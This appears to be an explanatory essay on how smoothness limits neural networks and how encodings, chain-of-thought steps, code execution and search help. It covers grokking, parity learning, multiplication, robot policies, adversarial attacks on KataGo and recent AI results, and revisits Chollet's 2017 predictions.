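| Inputs to the network | Photographs | Pictures of text | 3D MRI scans | New views of a scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
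| Position only | 19.32 | 18.40 | 26.14 | 22.41 |
| One wave per coordinate | 21.71 | 20.48 | 28.58 | 23.16 |
| Random frequencies | 25.57 | 30.47 | 34.51 | 25.48 |

Random frequencies reduce the error to about a quarter of its original value for photographs and to about a sixteenth for text, which has the sharpest edges.

Frequencies that are too high can make a network less accurate between training points. Suppose the training points are 1/32 apart. A cosine wave with 32 cycles per unit equals 1 at every training point and −1 halfway between, so it matches a constant on the training data. When Tancik and colleagues trained networks on 32 points of a curve, stronger high frequencies always lowered the training error, but the test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. The spread of the frequencies mattered much more than the shape of their distribution, so the researchers tuned only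 the spread, separately for each task. The method suits inputs with few dimensions, since the number of waves needed to cover every frequency grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Clock arithmetic

On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine is two. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. If we write the hours as ordinary numbers, the answer jumps from 11 to 0 each time the sum reaches a multiple of 12. The rule becomes smooth if we represent the hours as rotations, because adding five hours turns the hand by 5/12 of a circle wherever it starts.

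*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables for operations like this one. Each number was a separate symbol, so the transformer wasn't told which numbers were neighbors. When trained on half the table for division modulo 97, the network fitted that half in under 1,000 steps. It barely generalized for the first 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to come close to perfect accuracy on the other half. Power and colleagues named this delay grokking.

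"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" notes that some operations that look different are the same when the symbols are arbitrary. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3. If we rename these as 0, 1, 2 and 3, multiplication becomes addition modulo 4. For example, 2 × 4 = 3 becomes 1 + 2 = 3. Multiplication is therefore a rotation once the numbers are in the right order, even though its answers seem scattered in the usual order. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorized its training examples, even when trained on 95% of the table.

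Power and colleagues plotted the weights of a network trained on modular addition and saw the numbers arranged in a circle. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer used such circles to add modulo 113. It had learned to turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), with w = 2πk/113, for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The next layers combine the two inputs using

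cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and the matching formula for the sine. The score for each possible answer c is then a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the right answer would barely outscore some wrong ones. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer scores 1.4.

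The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with the fitted sum of cosines lowered the test loss further.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circles during training. The network first memorized the examples, then gradually built the circular solution while test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy rose abruptly only when weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero, removed the memorized answers. In their experiments, the delayed generalization did not occur without a restraint of this kind on the weights. But the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay, so weight decay is not always necessary.

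Later work found waves in many other networks, though not always in the same arrangement. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a few dominant frequencies in recurrent networks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a few frequencies often dominate for addition, while for multiplication the weights are biased toward either sines or cosines. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the task to up to five inputs and finds that the delay becomes less pronounced as inputs are added. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) covers operations such as combining permutations, where matrices replace rotations.

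*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that plain networks had used many more frequencies than transformers, and that changing the training settings could change the mechanism. It proposes one abstract algorithm behind these variants. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the appearance of the circles to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which some features become dominant because they had favorable starting weights.

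### Predicting a distribution over bins

The output can change form too. Instead of a single number, a network can output probabilities p₁ to p_k for k bins, and the prediction is the average of the bin centers, weighted by these probabilities. If the right answer is 3.2 and the bins are centered on whole numbers, one possible training target is a probability of 0.8 for bin 3 and 0.2 for bin 4. In the version that Imani, Luedemann and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression*, recommend, the target is a narrow bell curve that covers several bins. If c_i is the target probability of bin i, the loss is

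−(c₁·ln p₁ + c₂·ln p₂ + … + c_k·ln p_k)

They compared this loss with squared error on sin(αx). Both networks took longer to learn higher frequencies, but the binned network learned them much sooner. On a set of medical scans, where the task was to locate each image along the body, using bins reduced the average test error from 0.176 to 0.098. Assigning each target entirely to a single bin raised the error to 0.335, largely because this rounds the answers.

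With unlimited data and perfect training, both methods would predict almost the same average, so the benefit must come from elsewhere. Imani and colleagues tested several explanations, including better internal features and resistance to outliers, and concluded that bins make the optimization easier. The slope of the squared error grows with the size of the error, while the slope of the binned loss with respect to the score for bin i is p_i − c_i, which always lies between −1 and 1. *XQC* (2025) adds that, under its assumptions, the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature is bounded for the binned loss but not for squared error. When this ratio is large, gradient descent must take steps small enough for the most sharply curved directions, which makes progress slow in the flatter ones.

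The size of the benefit varies widely. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) used bins in reinforcement learning, where a network predicts future rewards partly from its own earlier predictions. Performance rose by about 30% on Atari games with one type of network and by 67% on a robot task. They credit the gains mainly to better handling of targets that are noisy or that shift during training.

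On tabular data, the targets do not shift, and the gains are small. In *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*, Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues (2026) tested 18 losses on 41 datasets, and most did not consistently beat well-tuned squared error. Smoothed bins reduced the error of a plain network by a median of 0.78%, whereas keeping squared error and switching to a newer optimizer reduced it by 1.5%. Predicting quantiles (the values below which 10%, 20% and so on of the answers fall) helped more consistently across four network designs, but only by about half a percent.

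### Robots with several valid actions

A robot can learn by imitating demonstrations. If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, training on squared error favors the average of the two, which steers the robot into the obstacle.

An implicit policy avoids this by scoring actions instead of producing one. Let a = −1 mean left and a = +1 mean right, let o be a measurement from the robot's camera, and let the score be

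E(o, a) = (a² − 1)² − o·a

The robot takes the action with the lowest score. When o is slightly positive, that action is close to +1, and when o is slightly negative, it is close to −1. The score changes smoothly with o, but the action jumps because the robot searches for the lowest score. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) notes the drawback that the robot has to run this search for every decision. A diffusion policy instead starts from random numbers and gradually removes noise until an action remains, so different starting numbers can lead to different actions.

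Diffusion policies and the closely related flow policies became popular partly because they can represent several valid actions. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested this explanation on 28 robot benchmarks by training the same architectures with squared error. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that require precision. On three benchmarks, the paper also replaced each flow policy's action with the average of 64 samples. If the samples had included moves both to the left and to the right, averaging them should have made success rates collapse, but the rates fell by only two to four percentage points.

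They traced the flow policies' advantage to a combination of two features: refining a predicted action in a second step, and training that step on actions with added noise. Their minimal policy with both features essentially matched the flow policies, even though it makes no random choices when in use. Policies with only one of the features did not. The flow policies were also no better at representing steep functions. On three benchmarks, they responded less sharply to changes in the observation than the squared-error policies did.

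Having several valid actions for the same situation does cause trouble when the training data contain more than one of them. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, estimated the number of distinct actions per situation in five standard benchmarks and got values between 1.0 and 1.23. They then recorded demonstrations in which a surgical robot could grasp tissue in two ways. A policy trained on squared error averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. Another policy learned only one of the grasps and succeeded 85% of the time, so a robot does not need to reproduce every valid action as long as it does not average them.

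Smoothness also limits policies that turn random numbers into actions. Suppose a continuous function has to turn a random number u from a standard bell curve into −1 or +1. It needs a ramp between them, and any u that lands on the ramp gives an invalid action. With slope L, the ramp is 2/L wide, and the chance of landing on it is about 0.8/L, or 8% for a slope of 10. Datres and colleagues proved that such a policy's Lipschitz constant limits how many well-separated actions it can produce with a given probability. In their simulated navigation tasks, the two policies with steep transitions succeeded at least 99% of the time, and the two with gentler transitions succeeded 41% and 47% of the time. The gentler two also had 16 routes to cover instead of two or four, so steepness may not explain the whole difference.

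*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that, in practice, diffusion policies often produce only one kind of action per observation. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because camera images have so many dimensions that two demonstrations rarely start from nearly the same observation, so a policy can fit both by switching sharply between them. One kind of action is usually enough to complete the task, but it is a drawback when another program has to choose the best of many different proposals.

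### Finding the encoding

Most of these encodings came from people who knew something about the problem, such as that angles wrap around or that pictures contain fine detail. Training does not reliably find them. When Tancik and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust the frequencies along with the weights, the frequencies hardly changed and the results did not improve. Training did find an encoding for modular addition, but only 56 different frequencies were possible there, and several together were enough.

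A hidden parity also has a simple encoding. Let v list a 1 for each position that counts and a 0 for each one that does not. Then v·x is the number of ones that count in the string x, and

cos(π·v·x)

is +1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd. This is a single Fourier feature, and anyone who knows v can give it to the network as an input, which leaves nothing else to learn. But the gradient bound for parity also covers networks with adjustable frequencies, so when v is random and the strings are long, gradient descent gets almost no hint of which way to move them. Any practical hint has to come from something other than the final answers, such as labels for intermediate results.

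## Step-by-step reasoning, code and search

Language models now turn written descriptions into working software. François Chollet argued that deep learning could not do this in *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on the Keras blog. He described a network as a chain of simple, continuous transformations, like uncrumpling a ball of paper one movement at a time. The whole chain must be differentiable for gradient descent to train it, and he considered this a significant constraint.

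Chollet argued that a deep learning model could not learn to turn product descriptions into code, even if it were trained on hundreds of thousands or millions of descriptions paired with code written by engineers. He also argued that deep learning could not do long-term planning or apply the scientific method, however much data was available. He wrote that even sorting a list was tremendously difficult to learn, and that more layers and more data would help only superficially.

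He gave two main reasons. For most programs, either no network of practical size can compute them or training cannot find the right weights. He also expected networks to work only on inputs close to their training data. A network would need thousands or millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, while people can work out the launch from physics.

The claim about size is too strong. Poggio showed that a network of polynomial size can compute the same outputs as any polynomial-time program for inputs of a given length. The claim about training has better support, since gradient descent fails to learn long hidden parities that a small network can represent.

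In a companion post on the Keras blog, *The future of deep learning*, Chollet predicted that future systems would combine networks with loops, memory and search. He noted that a recurrent network already runs its transformation inside a loop, but thought such networks were still extremely limited because each step is differentiable and the information passed between steps is a point in a continuous space. A language model also runs in a loop with differentiable steps, but it passes written text between them.

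### Eight bits as a running total

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes out before its answer and can read back. To find the parity of the string 10110010, a model can write a running total that is 1 when the number of ones so far is odd and 0 when it is even:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
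| Total so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last total is 0, so the parity is even. After the first step, each total depends on two bits, the previous total and the next bit of the string. The whole function has a sensitivity of 8, but each of these steps has a sensitivity of only 2, however long the string is. Two ReLUs are enough to compute one step.

Writing the total as a token also removes small numerical errors. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.02. The two-unit network carries forward any error in the previous total at full size, so after 25 steps the error could reach 0.5, halfway between the two possible answers. If the model instead writes whichever of 0 and 1 is closer, the next step starts from an exact value and the errors don't accumulate. Choosing a token is a jump that removes small differences here, although in the experiment by Du and colleagues such jumps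 turned tiny rounding differences into different texts.

Rounding does not help once the model has written the wrong token, because every later step builds on it. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps are all right is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a model computes parity in 100 steps with 99% accuracy per step, a second mistake cancels the first, so the final answer is right about 57% of the time, which is little better than guessing. In most other calculations, mistakes are less likely to cancel. To get all 100 steps right 99% of the time, a model needs 99.99% accuracy per step or a way to check its work. If a check catches nine out of ten mistakes and the model redoes those steps, the chance of getting every step right rises from 37% to about 90%.

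### Why the steps are easier to learn

The running total works only if the model already knows which bits count. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that written steps also help a transformer learn which bits count. The relevant bits are arranged in a tree, and each step computes the parity of two earlier values. A parity of 32 bits then takes 31 steps, and the last step gives the answer. During training, the transformer receives the correct earlier results when it predicts the next one.

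In the ±1 notation, each result is the product of two earlier values. Multiplying the result by that pair always gives 1, while multiplying it by any other pair gives about 0 on average. With 64 bits there are only 2,016 pairs at the start, so the right one stands out after a moderate number of examples. Leaving out constants, the useful part of the gradient is about 1/64², or 1/4,096. For a random parity of 64 bits learned from final answers alone, the useful part is about one four-billionth of the gradient's typical size, according to the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Kim and Suzuki proved that a single large gradient update is enough to learn parity when training includes the intermediate steps.

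The paper's transformer is much simpler than a real one. It has one layer, with a fixed function that turns the average of two ±1 values into their product, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

They also trained such transformers on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with 32 relevant bits. When they gave feedback only on the final answer, the model's output stayed near zero. When they gave feedback on every step but made the model build on its own earlier results, the steps improved, but the final answer remained at chance because errors low in the tree corrupted the results at every level above. Supplying the correct earlier results solved the problem. So did keeping each level of the tree switched off until the level below gave informative outputs.

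*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* reaches a similar conclusion about errors on new strings. Its error bound for parity grows exponentially with string length if the model doesn't write out its steps, but only linearly if it does. The result assumes an idealized training method that finds solutions with small weights and a flat loss.

Correct reasoning steps can still be hard to learn from if they come from different sources. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* considers two sources that always reach the same answers by different steps. Learning from either one alone is easy. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning from a mixture can be computationally hard if the source of each example depends on the question in a way that is hard to predict. This holds even when each training example is labeled with its source, because new questions come without labels.

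A model can also produce its own steps and learn from whether the final answer is right, which is a form of reinforcement learning. The first success is hard to get. If a problem takes six steps and each has ten equally likely continuations, only one of them right, a correct chain appears about once in a million attempts. If the model trains on one-step problems first and then adds a step at a time, a first success takes about ten attempts at each stage, or 60 in all. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* that such gradual training can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial, with parity as an example. This works only if the model already gives the right continuation a reasonable chance at each step.

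### Absorbing the steps

Once a transformer has learned to write out the steps, further training can remove them. In *Learning through Internalization*'s proof, the model first learns to write a running total over the relevant bits. Training then removes the first total, so the model must compute the second directly from the string. It can already compute the first total from the string, so it needs to find only one more relevant bit. Each later stage adds another bit, until the model gives the final parity without writing any intermediate totals.

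*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* removes the written steps for a whole level of the tree at a time. For 32 relevant bits, this takes five stages instead of 31, and the finished transformer has five layers, one for each level. In both proofs, which use simplified transformers, the written steps allow training to find a solution that the transformer could already represent but would otherwise fail to learn.

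The shortcut can make a model less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Learning through Internalization* also tests transformers on adding up to 25 numbers modulo n. Models that wrote every step did almost as well on inputs with unusual totals as on ordinary ones. After absorbing the steps, many models were still perfect on ordinary inputs but failed on unusual ones, and accuracy on the unusual inputs fell as training removed more steps. The paper suggests that without written steps the network has to combine many numbers at once, and that ordinary examples may not teach it to do so reliably.

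### Multiplication

Written steps do not guarantee that a model learns a general procedure. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (*Faith and Fate*, 2023) found that GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps gave the same pattern. Continuing the training for 60 passes through the data, at a cost of $50,000, did not produce the delayed generalization that Power and colleagues had seen in modular arithmetic.

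Even when the models got a product wrong, they often got its first and last digits right. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit can often be guessed from their first digits. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data. They argued that transformers might be inherently limited on such tasks, partly because early errors compound.

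The middle digits are harder. In 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the digit is 0 and 1 carries over. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 plus the carry, or 4, and the answer is 408. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten pairs of digits.

Bai and colleagues examined the small transformer that had learned to compute such products by training on written steps that were gradually removed. Its first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. The model represented digits as waves, much like the networks that learned clock arithmetic. A model with standard training got about 81% of individual digits right, but it lacked this wave structure and did not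 use all the input digits that the answer's middle digits depend on.

Accuracy on whole products rose to 99% when the model was also trained to predict the running sum in each column. Encoding probably explains part of the improvement, because the running sum rises gradually as the digit products grow, while the digit in the answer is the remainder after dividing that sum by 10. Like a parity, the remainder changes whenever any one of the products changes by 1.

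Bai and colleagues blame the failure on the long distances between digits that affect one another. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that this difficulty comes from how the problem is laid out. Wei placed the products of all pairs of bits in a grid where every update depends only on nearby cells. At each step, values move diagonally toward the first column, where each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to its neighbor.

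A network with 321 weights learned this update from numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied all 50 tested pairs of 4,096-bit numbers correctly, in about 4,100 steps. After each step, the system rounds every cell to a whole number. Without rounding, an error of 0.001 per step could add up to about 4.

Rounding alone was not enough. Transformers and other networks learned the single step perfectly from the same grids but failed when repeating it on larger ones. Wei attributes the transformers' failure to attention, which spreads differently as the grid grows. The successful network also relied heavily on the known method of long multiplication, which supplied the layout and the correct result of every training step. Wei's result does not contradict Bai and colleagues, because a middle digit does depend on distant inputs in a single pass, but over thousands of steps the same information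 can travel from neighbor to neighbor.

### Writing a program instead

A language model can avoid most of these steps by writing a program and letting a computer run it. In a later edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet uses sorting to contrast the two approaches. A network needs a massive amount of data to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained to sort ten. A few lines of Python code can sort a list of any length. He makes a similar point about addition, which he says language models that do not run code get right about 70% of the time.

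When a model writes a program to solve a problem, it can make mistakes only while writing, because the computer then carries out every step exactly. If the program takes ten decisions to write and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, the program has about a 90% chance of being correct. It can then run for a million steps without giving the model another chance to make a mistake. If a test shows whether the program works, a second independent attempt raises the chance of success to about 99%.

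A program is also a more suitable target for a network than the answer itself. A list has only one correct sorted version, but many different programs can produce it, and similar descriptions often call for similar code. Chollet suggests in the textbook that the space of useful programs may look much like a continuous manifold, even though each program is discrete. If so, a network could learn which part of that space to search, and a search could find a program there that passes the tests.

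### Search with a learned evaluation

Chess and Go programs had already combined networks and search in this way. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 1.5 million sequences. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, which gives nearly four billion sequences. If a network picks the five most promising moves each time, only 625 sequences remain. A network also estimates the chance of winning from the position at the end of each sequence, so the search can stop before the game ends.

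Search can correct many of the network's mistakes. Suppose a network rates move A at 60% and move B at 55%, but the opponent has a winning reply to A. If the network evaluates the position correctly once that reply is on the board, searching one move further is enough to reject A. The network can therefore remain a fairly smooth function of the position while the search handles the sudden change. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, its strongest Go program, had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone had 3,055.

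During training, AlphaGo Zero's network also learned to predict the moves that the search preferred. *Learning through Internalization* cites this as an example of the same process by which networks absorb written steps.

A network can learn to play very strong chess in a single pass, without search, by training on evaluations that search produced. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights on about 15 billion evaluations from Stockfish, a leading chess program that uses search. The transformer reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs its rating was only about 2,300. It sometimes failed to finish off a won game because many moves had nearly the same predicted chance of winning and it had no plan for choosing among them.

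### Rings that Go programs misjudge

Search helps less when the evaluation is wrong in the same way along every line of play. In work first published in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo continues to rate its position as winning until it is too late to save the ring from capture.

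The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to play at a superhuman level. The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs can beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned its method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

More search made the attack less successful but did not stop it. The capture can lie many moves ahead, and if the network rates all the positions before it as safe, nothing in those ratings directs the search further along that line. Averaging the ratings of thousands of positions removes random errors, but not an error common to all of them.

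In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses, including training on the attacks and replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. New attacks beat all three, so the weakness can't come only from the small patches that a convolutional network works with.

### Programs, proofs and puzzles in 2026

Running a program or checking a proof can catch errors that a learned evaluation would miss, because the check does not share the network's blind spots. This may be one reason progress has been so fast in programming and mathematics.

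AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and coding agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. In September 2026, people using two such agents broke the public record for factoring an RSA challenge number twice in 16 days, raising it from 829 to 896 bits. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), the agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors. No network had to learn to map a number's digits to its factors, which is a very irregular function.

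Long, loosely defined work is still harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Such work has no simple test a model can use to detect its mistakes.

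In mathematics, the proof assistant Lean provides such a test by checking every step. Without it, a 10,000-step proof with 99.99% accuracy per step would have only a 37% chance of being right. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version followed the next day, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

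Unchecked mathematics still contains ordinary mistakes. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one model and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

Chollet designed ARC-AGI to measure how well a system adapts to new problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to another grid. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, language models grew about 50,000-fold in scale between 2019 and 2025, but their scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 0% to about 10% without extra reasoning at test time. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at about $200 per puzzle and 88% at more than $20,000 per puzzle.

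The second version was harder. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3 scored 3%, although the textbook puts the score in the low double digits. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

A third version, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with interactive environments. Frontier models initially scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The software around a network can therefore greatly affect its score.

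### Did the predictions fail?

Taken literally, several of them did. Chollet wrote that a deep learning model could not turn a product description into code "no matter how much data you throw at" it. Systems built around transformers, which are deep learning models, now do this, and most of what these models can do comes from gradient descent on large amounts of data. These systems also produce original mathematics, although Chollet had said that deep learning models could not reason or apply the scientific method.

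Chollet's own later account, in *Deep Learning with Python*, is different. The book repeats the 2017 argument almost unchanged and says that making models larger brought no progress on the problems he had described. It says the change came in 2024, when systems began to search, or to adapt their weights, while working on a problem. Chollet credits o3 with the first signs of "genuine fluid intelligence" in an AI model. On this reading, discrete steps and search supplied what the smooth mapping lacked, much as the 2017 companion post had predicted.

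Several comparisons support this reading. AlphaGo Zero lost more than 2,000 rating points without its search, and language models did poorly on the first ARC-AGI puzzles until they could reason at length. Reinforcement learning, which the companion post lists as a way to train non-differentiable systems, now plays a large part in teaching models to write useful steps.

But the systems that succeeded are not quite the ones Chollet expected. He thought generating networks with built-in loops and other programming tools would be far easier than generating source code directly, yet language models write ordinary source code. He also expected backpropagation to lose its place as the main training method. He doubted that a loop of differentiable steps could do much, but a language model with a chain of thought is such a loop, in which the model chooses a token between steps. People wrote the loop,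 the code interpreter and the proof checker, while the network learned which steps to write and which programs to try.

This reading also overstates the role of continuity in the failures. Transformers can internalize the steps of a parity calculation and compute the answer in one pass, and a network without search can play chess at grandmaster level. In both cases, a smooth mapping was sufficient once the network was trained on more informative data than final answers alone. A fixed number of layers does limit what a network can compute on longer problems, but writing out the steps removes this limit by letting the amount of computation grow with the problem.

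The textbook also says that solving the second version of ARC-AGI would need something beyond the techniques of early 2025. A score of 95.8% does not show whether this claim was right, because it measures the whole system. Researchers would have to test the same weights with and without written steps, search and code to separate their contributions.
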